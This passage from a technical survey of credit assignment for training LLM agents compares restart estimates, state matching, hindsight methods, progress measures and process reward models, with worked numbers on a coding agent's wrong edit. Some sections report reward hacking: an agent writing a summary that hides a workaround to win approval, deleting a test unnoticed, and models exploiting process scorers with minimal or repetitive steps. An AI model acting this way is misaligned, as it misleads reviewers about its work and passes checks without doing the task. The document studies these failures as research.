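A more direct way to estimate the chance of approval at some point is to go back there and let the agent finish the task several times. VinePPO, a 2025 method for mathematical reasoning that Zhang also describes, does this from points within a solution. With $K$ continuations from history $h_t$, the estimate is

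$$\hat{V}(h_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R\left(\tau_t^{(k)}\right)$$

where $\tau_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th continuation. The estimate just after turn 12 minus the estimate just before it gives the turn's credit. Its average is 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28, the correct answer, and nobody has to train a predictor.

This method needs many continuations. With eight from each point, the difference has a standard error of 0.20, so a real effect of −0.28 could easily be missed. Reducing the standard error to half the effect takes 17 continuations from each point. For all 60 turns that is 1,020 continuations, or about 30,000 extra turns, to divide one verdict. If the chance of approval drops only once, we can find the drop by repeatedly testing the halfway point, which takes six restart points and about 100 continuations. That search can fail if the chance goes up and down.

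In mathematics, returning to an earlier step is easy because the solution is only text. A coding agent also changes files and databases, and it may call outside services that won't return the same response twice. Zhang distinguishes between giving a model the same text again, resuming its exact internal state, and restoring the computer it was working on. Only restoring the computer would undo the edit at turn 12. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical restarts to see how much the results differ when the action is the same.

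### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

If several attempts at a task reach the same situation by themselves, a training procedure can compare them without restarting anything. GiGPO, another 2025 method, groups steps where the agent saw the same observation, and compares what happened next. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its step credit as

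$$A^S_t = \frac{G_t - \mu_{\text{group}}}{\sigma_{\text{group}}}$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted reward after step $t$, and $\mu_{\text{group}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{group}}$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. GiGPO adds this to the usual credit for the whole attempt.

Suppose that in eight attempts at the database task, three edit the right file and five edit the wrong one, and the reviewer approves two of the three and none of the five. All eight attempts face the same choice at turn 12, and their average result is 0.25. Without the discount and the division by $\sigma_{\text{group}}$, each wrong edit gets −0.25. GRPO makes the same comparison, so this is no improvement on it.

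The improvement comes in later turns. By turn 20, the five attempts that edited the wrong file are in a different state from the other three. All five failed, so their group's average is zero and running the tests gets no blame.

But this works only if the procedure can distinguish the two states. If the last thing the agent saw before running the tests was "file saved", whichever file it edited, all eight attempts fall into one group, and a test run after a wrong edit gets −0.25 again. HGPO, a later method, also compares the recent history, which reduces this problem but leaves fewer attempts in each group.

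Because of the discount, state matching can discourage wasted steps, which a final verdict often misses. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a successful 22-step attempt at a simulated household task in which the agent went back to places it had already searched. GRPO gave positive credit to all 22 steps. Suppose an agent was in the same state at steps 5 and 15 of such an attempt, and the discount factor is 0.95. The final reward of 1 is worth 0.42 at step 5 and 0.70 at step 15. The action at step 5, which began a ten-step detour, gets less than the average of the two, 0.56, so this part of its credit is negative.

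In open-ended tasks, though, exact states seldom recur. Yin and colleagues therefore match similar turns in their method, Self-Credit. Two searches count as the same action if they retrieve mostly the same documents. The agent also writes summaries of its work that cite the turns with important evidence, and the procedure checks these citations against the other attempts:

- If at least two failed attempts cite a similar turn and no successful one does, the turn can get extra blame.
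- If at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed one does, it gets the most extra praise.
- If both kinds of attempt cite it, its credit stays as it was.

This prevents the agent from inflating its credit by citing everything. In the coding example, the wrong edit could get extra blame if the agent cited it. But uncited turns keep their ordinary credit, so the test run would still get the usual blame for the rejection.

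### Looking back from the outcome

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) compares the probability that the agent took a particular action, given the outcome, with the policy's original probability of taking it. If the action made no difference to the outcome, the two probabilities are equal.

For approval, Bayes' rule gives the hindsight probability, as *GraphHCA* (2026) shows:

$$h(a \mid s, \text{approved}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, P(\text{approved} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{approved} \mid s)}$$

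Out of 100 attempts, 40 edit the right file and the reviewer approves 32 of them. The other 60 edit the wrong file and the reviewer approves 6. So 6 of the 38 approved attempts edited the wrong file. The probability of that action falls from 60% beforehand to 16% in hindsight, a ratio of 0.26. The advantage follows directly:

$$A(s, a) = V(s)\left[\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{approved})}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right] = 0.38 \times (0.26 - 1) = -0.28$$

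At turn 20, approved attempts ran the tests just as often as other attempts, so the ratio is 1 and the credit is zero.

That calculation uses probabilities we made up. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, get theirs from the agent's own language model. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful result to the prompt and measures how probable the model now finds each action it took. It then divides this score, $p^{\text{hind}}_t$, by the average over the attempt:

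$$\rho_t = \frac{p^{\text{hind}}_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} p^{\text{hind}}_k}$$

HCAPO estimates an action's value by multiplying the final reward by $\rho_t$ and a discount, with limits on extreme values. It standardises these estimates across the attempts and adds the result to GRPO's credit. The model only has to score existing text, so this takes just 8.3% of the training time.

But HCAPO's ratio differs from the one in the theory because HCAPO never measures how probable the action was before the model knew the outcome. Suppose the average hindsight score in a successful attempt is 0.5. Editing the right file scores 0.84, so $\rho$ is 1.7. Listing the files, which the agent does 95% of the time anyway, scores 0.95, so $\rho$ is 1.9. The routine step gets more credit than the decisive one, although the correct ratios are 1.0 for listing the files and 2.1 for the edit.

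Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) fixed this in *RELACE* by scoring each action both with and without the outcome in the prompt. They also point out that when the reward is zero, every weighted value is zero, whatever the hindsight scores are. HCAPO has the same limitation, so neither method's hindsight scores can separate the wrong edit from the sensible test run in the rejected 60-turn attempt. Both methods have to learn the difference from approved attempts, by giving extra credit to the turns that mattered in them.

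A language model's judgment of which steps mattered can also be wrong. Zhang notes that knowing the outcome isn't enough to separate luck from contribution, and people also struggled to do this in the experiments described in the previous section.

### Measuring progress towards a known answer

When the correct answer is known, a training procedure can check after each turn whether the agent's transcript makes that answer easier to predict. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching a large collection of documents.

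They took a frozen copy of the model and measured the average log-probability $\bar{\ell}_k$ that it gave to each token of the correct answer after $k$ turns. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar{\ell}_k + 0.1$, and the credit for the next turn is

$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Each step's credit is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the gap before it to the gap after it. Halving the gap therefore earns 0.69 whatever its starting size, and going from 0.2 to 0.1 counts far more than going from 5.1 to 5.0. As with RUDDER, the intermediate terms cancel when the credits are added up, so repeating a search that adds nothing earns nothing.

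The benefit of a useful search often appears only when the agent opens one of the results. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own progress and that of the next two turns. It adds this average, with a small weight, to GRPO's credit.

To apply this to the coding example, we have to treat a correct configuration change as the known answer. Suppose the gap is 1.2 before turn 12 and the wrong edit raises it to 1.3. Turn 12 then gets a credit of −0.08. At turn 41 the error message includes the name of the file the service tried to read, and the gap falls from 1.3 to 0.65. Starting the service gets a credit of +0.69 before averaging.

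TRACE would therefore reward the check for exposing the fault, even though the agent ignored the message and the reviewer rejected the work. This is attractive because a failed attempt can contain useful investigation. But the error message comes 29 turns after the wrong edit at turn 12, far beyond the three-turn average, so the edit gets only the small penalty from the frozen model's immediate response. If that model can't tell the two files apart, the penalty may be zero.

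Tao and colleagues tested only questions with short answers. They doubt that the same measure would work for a change spanning several files, or for a request where the user's preferences are unclear. A frozen model may assign a low probability to one correct solution simply because there are many others.

### Learning step scores from comparisons

Sometimes there is no correct answer, only a judgment that one attempt was better than another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, turned such judgments into step scores. Their method, OPRL, trains a copy of the agent to make the preferred attempts more probable. An action's score is how much more probable the copy finds it than the agent did:

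$$r(h_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the copy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent that made the attempts, and $\beta$ sets the scale. To train the copy, OPRL adds up the scores in each attempt and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two totals:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\sum_{t} r(h^+_t, a^+_t) - \sum_{t} r(h^-_t, a^-_t)\right)$$

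The plus signs mark the preferred attempt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability.

Suppose that after training on many comparisons, the copy edits the wrong file with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6. With $\beta = 0.5$, that edit gets a score of $0.5 \log 0.5 = -0.35$. If preferred and rejected attempts ran the tests equally often, training should leave the probability of running them about the same, so the test run gets a score of about zero. As with LfDI's comparisons of driving segments, a single comparison can't separate the two actions.

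Liu and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, the step scores add up to the attempt's true value, apart from a constant for each task. However, *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) warns that with too few comparisons, a model can get the totals right but distribute the reward wrongly within each attempt, and so fail on new behaviour.

These models may also barely distinguish between steps. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a standard reward model's scores were almost flat within each clip of a simulated robot closing a box. The model only needs to give the preferred clip a slightly higher total, which it can do by scoring every step a little higher. That model was not OPRL, but OPRL's loss allows the same shortcut.

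### What finer credit gained in experiments

Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and on the simulated shop WebShop. They averaged three runs of a 7-billion-parameter model and took the results for the other methods from earlier papers. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed or questions answered correctly:

| Task | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
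| ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| WebShop | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| Search questions, mean of seven sets | – | 47.2 | 47.3 |

(The paper prints 48.3 as HCAPO's average on search questions, but its seven results average 47.3.)

Both methods are clearly better than GRPO, but hindsight was barely better than state matching. Even its one-point lead on WebShop is uncertain, because *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* lists GiGPO's success rate there as 75.2% in one published version and 77.8% in another. HCAPO's agents did finish shopping tasks in fewer steps, about 5.8 compared with 7.8 for GRPO's. However, these tasks are much shorter than 60 turns.

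State matching did badly on a harder search task. When Tao and colleagues trained agents with up to 60 tool calls per question, GiGPO did worse than GRPO at both model sizes. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches:

| Model | GRPO | GiGPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 30.0 | 27.7 | 35.6 |
| 30 billion parameters | 36.4 | 33.0 | 42.6 |

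This is probably because searches rarely produce the same observation twice, while household tasks involve few rooms and objects. Tao and colleagues used the same models, training questions and final reward for every method, so their comparison is fairer than one with copied results. In their more detailed tests, each a single training run, accuracy fell to 28.9% when credit from later turns reached too far back, which was worse than using no step credit.

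Self-Credit also did well on BrowseComp-Plus, but Yin and colleagues kept only 83 questions for testing, so its leads over the strongest alternatives amount to about seven and five questions. It led on two other search benchmarks by 4.9 and 4.7 points.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* provides the best evidence that it matters which step gets which credit. Its method, GACA, mixes the credit for the whole attempt with GiGPO's step credit. The weight on step credit, $\lambda_t$, is larger when the agent's response was more surprising:

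$$\lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\, c_t,\ 1)$$

Here $c_t$ compares the average improbability of the response's tokens with the average for the attempt, so an ordinary response has $c_t = 1$. The idea is that an agent is more likely to be making a real choice when several responses seem plausible. The researchers varied the mixture on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| How the credit was mixed | Success rate |
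|---|---|
| Whole-attempt credit only | 85.9% |
| Step credit only | 84.6% |
| Half of each at every step | 93.1% |
| More step credit for surprising responses | 96.9% |
| The same weights, shuffled among the steps | 88.5% |

Shuffling each attempt's weights among its steps lowered success by eight points, to below the result with an equal mixture. Neither kind of credit alone worked as well as the two together, which suggests that step credit should supplement the final verdict, not replace it. Each result comes from one training run, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same 128 tasks on which they report results. But the main run's final checkpoint reached 96.1%, so choosing the best one made little difference in that run.

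OPRL's gains are harder to compare. Liu and colleagues report that goal completion rose by up to 14% when agents role-played social situations with copies of themselves, and by up to 48% when they talked to GPT-4o.

### When the true credit is unknowable

Better results don't prove that a method found the right turn. Zhang's survey includes two propositions about when anyone could.

The first concerns the kind of restart described in the opening section, where only the action changes. The average difference in results between an action $a$ and an alternative $a'$ then estimates the effect without bias:

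$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid \text{same restored state}\right]$$

A turn's credit depends on the alternative it is compared with. The wrong edit at turn 12 has an effect of 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70 compared with editing the right file, and −0.28 compared with the agent's usual mixture of choices. Both numbers are correct, so any claim about a turn's credit should include the comparison used.

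The second proposition is that without such restarts, we may not be able to tell from a log even whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with a hidden variable $Z$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. We can think of $Z$ as the type of server a program runs on. The agent installs the program with script 0 or script 1, and something outside the log makes it use the script whose number matches the server type. Every installation succeeds.

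The log never mentions the server. It contains the same text every time, followed by one of two scripts and a success. Two very different worlds would produce this log:

| Server | Script used | Result in the log | Other script in world A | Other script in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | success | success | failure |
| 1 | 1 | success | failure | success |

In world A, script 1 works on both servers and script 0 works only on server 0. Always using script 1 would succeed every time, and always using script 0 would succeed half the time, so choosing script 1 has an effect of +1/2. In world B the scripts swap roles and the effect is −1/2. More log entries wouldn't help, because the log never records what the other script would have done on the same server.

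Learning from logs can still work. It fails in this example because something missing from the log decided the action. If the agent had chosen randomly, using only the text in the log, each script would sometimes have run on the wrong server, and the failures would have shown which script was better. An agent in training normally chooses this way, which is why equal credit can be right on average.

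The danger returns when the credit method has less information than the agent had. GiGPO matches steps by their latest observation, which may not show which file the agent edited, and a log may leave out instructions that a colleague gave by phone. A language model that reads such a log has no more information about the cause than any other reader, however convincing its explanation.

Zhang treats predictions and model judgments as substitutes for the real effect until someone checks them against actual restarts. They can still be useful, as the experiments above show. A reasonable compromise would be to restart a small sample of attempts and check whether the substitutes attribute the failure to the same turns.

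### When a person gives the verdict

The training runs with HCAPO, RELACE, GACA, Self-Credit and TRACE all used automatic rewards, and OPRL's comparisons came from rules or a model. But in experiments for *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021), people saw short videos of two attempts side by side. That method assumes that a person judges every moment separately and adds up the results with equal weight, though the paper cites the peak-end rule as a reason to doubt this.

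Restarts are the hardest method to use with human judges. At 20 minutes per verdict, judging the 1,020 continuations in the earlier calculation would take 340 hours for a single 60-turn attempt, so in practice a reward model would have to judge them. The restarts would then measure how each turn affects the reward model's score, which would reflect any mistakes the model learned from people.

Return decomposition needs only one verdict per attempt, but it needs many attempts. On a very simple simulated task, *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* starts training its predictor only after more than 256 episodes. That many human reviews would take about 85 hours, and a coding agent's predictor would probably need far more. State matching and Self-Credit, like GRPO, need verdicts on several attempts at the same job.

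TRACE requires the reviewer to supply the answer. A reviewer who rejects the database change could write the correct one, which might be worthwhile for a short fix, but for most software this would mean doing the agent's job.

Comparisons take less effort from each reviewer, although comparing two 60-turn attempts still means a lot of reading. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that credit is easier to assign when people compare shorter segments. But a reviewer couldn't tell from a segment ending before turn 41 that anything had gone wrong.

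All these methods except TRACE, which measures progress towards a known answer, divide credit for the verdict even when the verdict is wrong. Suppose the agent writes a summary at turn 60 that hides the workaround, raising the chance of approval from 2% to 40%. A perfect predictor would give that turn +0.38, which is larger than the penalty for the wrong edit. Restarts and hindsight would also credit the summary. The agent would learn to hide workarounds faster with more precise credit than with equal credit, which would teach it slowly, along with a lot of noise.

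Before running restarts, a developer might consider asking people about the steps directly. The experts who labelled the Who&When logs spent about 27 minutes on each log. At that rate, they could have searched roughly 740 failed attempts for the decisive mistake in the 340 hours needed to judge one attempt's continuations.

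## Judging the steps instead of the result

A person who reads the log can judge each turn directly, so no algorithm has to work out which turns were responsible for the final verdict. A process reward model learns from such judgments to score turns that nobody has read. Researchers first tried this on mathematics, where a step is a line of a written solution. An agent's steps are harder to judge because a turn that looks sensible may be useless and a strange one may be necessary.

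### How people label steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a school mathematics problem, a reference solution and a model's solution. The annotators marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones counted as incorrect. After dropping ambiguous problems and annotators who often disagreed with others, the researchers had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

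Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 usable labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), and released them as PRM800K. A step was positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative if it was incorrect. Labelers knew the final answer but saw no reference solution, since one might have biased them towards a single route. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

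In an early phase, labelers could write a step when all the model's suggestions were bad. Many solutions then stalled, with steps that were reasonable but got no closer to an answer. Labelers later judged complete solutions instead, stopping at the first step they marked negative. The researchers also selected wrong solutions for labeling that their current reward model scored highly. In a simulation with a model as the labeler, this kind of selection made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

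Judging steps only up to the first mistake saves work, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that it can be unclear what a "correct" step means after that. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formally defines correctness so that any solution with an incorrect step must end in a wrong answer. This definition suits proofs better than agents, because an agent can edit the wrong file, notice, fix it, and still succeed.

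In the opening example, Uesato and colleagues' rule would mark turns 12 to 60 as incorrect. Using those labels directly as credit would punish 49 turns for one mistake, even the check at turn 41 that exposed it. The useful information is that the labels change at turn 12.

### From labels to credit

A process reward model reads the task and the steps so far, and estimates how people would label the latest step. Its training makes the human labels $y_t$ more probable:

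$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \log p_\phi(y_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The simplest way to use the reward model is to have it pick the best of many attempts by the agent, which leaves the agent unchanged. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were acceptable, which slightly favours short solutions. For agents the effect could be large. If every step has a probability of 0.99, a 10-step solution scores 0.90 and a 60-step one scores 0.55.

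Uesato and colleagues also used step scores in training. At each step they sampled 96 continuations from their model, used the reward model to pick one, and repeated the process from there. They then trained the model to imitate the finished solutions. Each choice depended only on the score at that step, much like TAMER with its discount factor of 0.

A policy gradient can also use the scores, crediting each step with either its own score or the sum of the scores that follow it. Many systems add this step credit to the credit for the final result. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their OPRL paper, gives the two equal weight.

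### Two early comparisons

The headline comparison in Uesato and colleagues' study was between a model rewarded only for correct final answers and one that imitated complete human solutions. Both then chose among 96 attempts:

| Training | How it chose an answer | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
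| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The answers were about equally accurate, but with training on final answers, more of the correct ones came from bad reasoning. In one solution, the model claimed that there are "2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks. The reasoning figures are noisy because they cover only 200 problems per model. The 19.8% figure drops to 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and rises to 31.7% if one was enough.

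The outcome reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels 77% of the time, apparently because checking the steps was easier to learn than working out the answer. This fits the theorem that a model can learn about steps from judgments of totals. But Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is a favourable case, because bad steps rarely lead to correct answers. In other settings, a bad step such as manipulating a user might well lead to a high rating.

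Lightman and colleagues found a larger benefit. Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 attempts at each. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each, it picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of label differed. Step labels still gave better results at every data size, although they came from the large process reward model rather than from people. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in answers because Uesato's team had few step labels.

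However, Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their experiment shows that step labels produce a better judge of finished work, but not that an agent learns better from that judge.

### Labels that come from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so much of the later work replaces them. Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method by Wang and colleagues, restarts from the middle of a solution, much as VinePPO does. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes it as labeling each step with the share of continuations from that step that end correctly.

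That share measures the chance of eventual success, which can be very different from what a person would think of the step. In the coding example, with an approving reviewer as the test of success, the labels would be:

| Turn | Action | First-mistake rule | Approved continuations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Edits the wrong file | Incorrect | 10% | −28 points |
| 20 | Runs the tests | Incorrect | 10% | 0 |
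| 41 | Starts the service | Incorrect | 10% | 0 |
| 42 | Begins the workaround | Incorrect | 2% | −8 points |

A person judging each turn on its merits would probably approve of running the tests. The 10% score is accurate, but it reflects problems that existed before the agent ran them. Training therefore has to use the change in the score from one turn to the next, or compare alternative actions at the same turn.

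The two kinds of label can also disagree in the other direction. If the agent deletes a useful test and the reviewer never notices, the approval rate stays at 38% and the deletion looks harmless, though a person watching that turn would object. Like the advantage, labels based on approval rates also depend on which model finishes the task.

Scoring a step by its continuations also requires a reliable way to check their final results. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists Math-Shepherd among the methods that don't cover open-ended written proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Much of the work people give to agents also lacks an answer that can be checked this way.

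### Process reward models for agents

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, applied the idea to ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. The method, AgentPRM, runs the agent many times and collects the attempts in which it took action $a$ in state $s$. Their average discounted result is the target for the process reward model:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}(s,a)} G(\tau)$$

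Here $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of attempts that contain that action in that state, and $G(\tau)$ is the discounted reward from that point on. The agent then learns to prefer the higher-scoring of two responses at the same turn. This avoids the problem with turn 20, because an earlier wrong edit lowers the scores for running the tests and for skipping them by the same amount.

Choudhury repeated the cycle three times with a 3-billion-parameter model, collecting 10,000 attempts each time. Success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. Success reached 91.0% when the process reward model also chose among 16 responses at every turn. An automatic check of the final result provided all the feedback.

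In one longer run, the agent learned to exploit the scorer. After 400 training steps, its success rate started to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its process score kept rising. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data to see whether they would expose the problem, but all their scores rose too. Only the true success rate did, and when people judge success, measuring that rate requires more of their judgments.

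For software agents, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, use a written rubric for each issue. It can specify which files should change, what kind of edit to expect and how many steps are reasonable. A model trained on comparisons then gives the finished run a score $s$ between 0 and 1, which training combines with the test result:

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-m)\,s & \text{if the tests fail} \\ m + (1-m)\,s & \text{if they pass} \end{cases}$$

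The constant $m$ lies between 0.5 and 1, so a run that passes always gets a higher reward than one that fails. Han and colleagues call their scorer a process reward model, but it gives one score to the whole run. Under GRPO, the test run at turn 20 would therefore still get as much blame as the wrong edit.

The rubric helps distinguish between failed attempts. Suppose $m = 0.7$ and two failed attempts have rubric scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0.24 and 0.06, whereas tests alone would have given both zero. But GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, so in a group of two, these attempts get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as a pass and a failure would. A bad rubric can therefore do the most harm when every attempt fails.

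On SWE-bench Verified's 500 issues, the rubric raised the success rate from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Each model solved 12 to 14 more issues and used about 10% fewer tokens. A language model wrote the rubrics used for training, and models also made the comparisons.

The same scorer helped more when it judged proposed actions one turn at a time. Without further training, it raised the larger model's success rate to 71.2% by choosing each next action, which took 37 minutes per issue. Running complete attempts in parallel and picking one gave 69.9% and took 64 minutes.

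*SWE-MILE* (2026) describes another system, SWE-Shepherd, that does label individual actions. It uses rules about which files the agent opened, what it changed, what the tests reported and whether it repeated itself. Such rules are easy to apply, but a rule that rewards opening relevant files doesn't measure whether the agent learned anything from them.

### What people find in agents' steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has human labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs in web research, tool use and customer service. A step got +1 if it advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but had little effect, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Two people with computer science degrees labelled each run independently. They agreed on 89.1% of steps and settled the rest by discussion.

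The annotators had help, including official solutions and suggested labels from three language models. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the models' suggestions, 84.1% of its labels matched the originals. So the suggestions may have made people's labels slightly more alike, but they didn't determine them.

The results are good evidence against blaming every step for a failure:

| Tasks | Correct steps in failed runs | Incorrect steps in successful runs |
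|---|---|---|
| Simpler research questions (HotpotQA) | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| Harder research questions (GAIA) | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| Tool use (BFCL) | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 47.3% | 8.0% |

The labelling rules probably make failed runs look worse than they were. Once an agent makes a mistake, annotators give −1 to every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. By this rule, the test run at turn 20 could get −1 just because it came after the wrong edit.

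That is harmless, and may even help, if the labels are only used to choose between finished runs. Fan and colleagues had a model pick the best of eight attempts at GAIA questions, first by predicted success and then by step labels. Predicted success led to a correct pick 56.6% of the time. With step labels, the strongest judge picked correctly 64.2% of the time when it carried errors forward and 50.9% when it judged each step alone. The percentages fit a test of 53 questions, so step labels with errors carried forward gained about four correct picks over predicted success. If the labels are used for training, the same rule could teach the agent not to run tests.

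The best of 20 models matched 81.6% of the human labels but found the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs. Neutral steps were especially hard. Often nobody can tell whether a search was useful until the agent either uses or ignores what it found. The models tended to label neutral steps as correct, so an agent trained on their labels might learn to explore far more than it needs to.

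### What it costs to label 60 turns

These runs averaged only 8.5 steps. A 60-turn coding run would produce a log of roughly 120,000 tokens, at about 2,000 tokens per turn, which is close to the figure in Zhang's survey. At three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need over six hours to read it all once. A reviewer would skip most of the tool output, so the other estimates below assume a time per turn. All of them assume a wage of $50 an hour.

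| Method | Hours per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the finished work, 20 minutes | 0.3 | $17 |
| One person, 30 seconds per turn | 0.5 | $25 |
| Two people, 90 seconds per turn, 5 minutes to discuss each disagreement | 4.1 | $204 |
| One person reading the whole log | 6.3 | $313 |

The third estimate assumes disagreement on 11% of turns, as in Fan and colleagues' study. Longer and more technical logs would probably produce more disagreement. Careful judgment is slow even without step labels. Three-way labelling and checking of verdicts on computer-use runs took about 800 hours for *OSReward* (2026).

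If each attempt takes 4.1 hours to label, labelling the 51,200 attempts in an academic training experiment would take about 100 years of full-time work. Labelling 1,000 attempts to train a process reward model would take about two years and cost $204,000, which a company might well pay.

Finding one serious mistake can still take less reviewing time with step labels than with verdicts. In the simplified task with one decisive choice, finding that choice took about 63 verdicts, or 21 hours of reviewing. In that time, annotators could label every turn of five runs. About half of those runs would contain the wrong edit, so if the annotators recognised it, they would provide two or three clear examples of the mistake at turn 12. If both files looked equally plausible to them, which can easily happen because reviewers find errors hard to locate, the agent would learn nothing about the choice from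 the five runs.

### Steps that please the scorer

An agent rewarded for each good-looking step can produce more such steps without completing the task. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on PRM800K's human labels and used it to train models for mathematics. When they added up the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed almost immediately.

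They show why with a nine-step solution. Its first three steps were preliminary thinking, which the scorer liked, and the other six were the solution, which contained mistakes. The sum for each step includes its own score and all later ones:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
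| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When a step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step onward, the model learns that thinking is rewarded and solving isn't, so it stops solving. Longer solutions make this worse, because each extra step with a positive score adds to the credit of every step before it.

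Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest step score. If $w$ is the worst step, the credit is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In the example, this would give −0.70 to steps 1 to 7 and zero to the last two. In practice they use a softer version, which multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores and then adds up the results:

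$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\kappa}}\, r_i$$

The constant $\kappa$ controls how strongly the worst step dominates. In the last column of the table, where $\kappa = 1$, every step of the faulty solution becomes less likely, and the first mistake gets the largest penalty.

In the coding example, the strict version would not penalize the test run or the check as long as turn 12 had the lowest score. It would penalize turns 1 to 11 along with turn 12, but with a baseline those extra penalties tend to cancel across attempts, and they add noise to 11 turns that weren't at fault instead of 59. If the scorer gave the failed connection the lowest score, though, turn 41 would get the full penalty.

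PURE matched the performance of training on automatically checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. It did best when 10% of the problems also had checked answers, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. This is some of the most direct evidence that human step labels can be used to train a model and not just to rank its answers, although they were used indirectly, through a reward model.

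Even when they took the minimum, Cheng and colleagues saw models cheat by producing a single step, or none at all. In other runs, the automatic checker accepted long, repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes both summing and averaging step scores as typical ways to score a data-analysis agent's whole run. Averaging avoids rewarding longer runs, but training on the average could teach an agent to quit early. In Fan and colleagues' study, the model with the lowest success rate had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks and made fewer mistakes afterwards.

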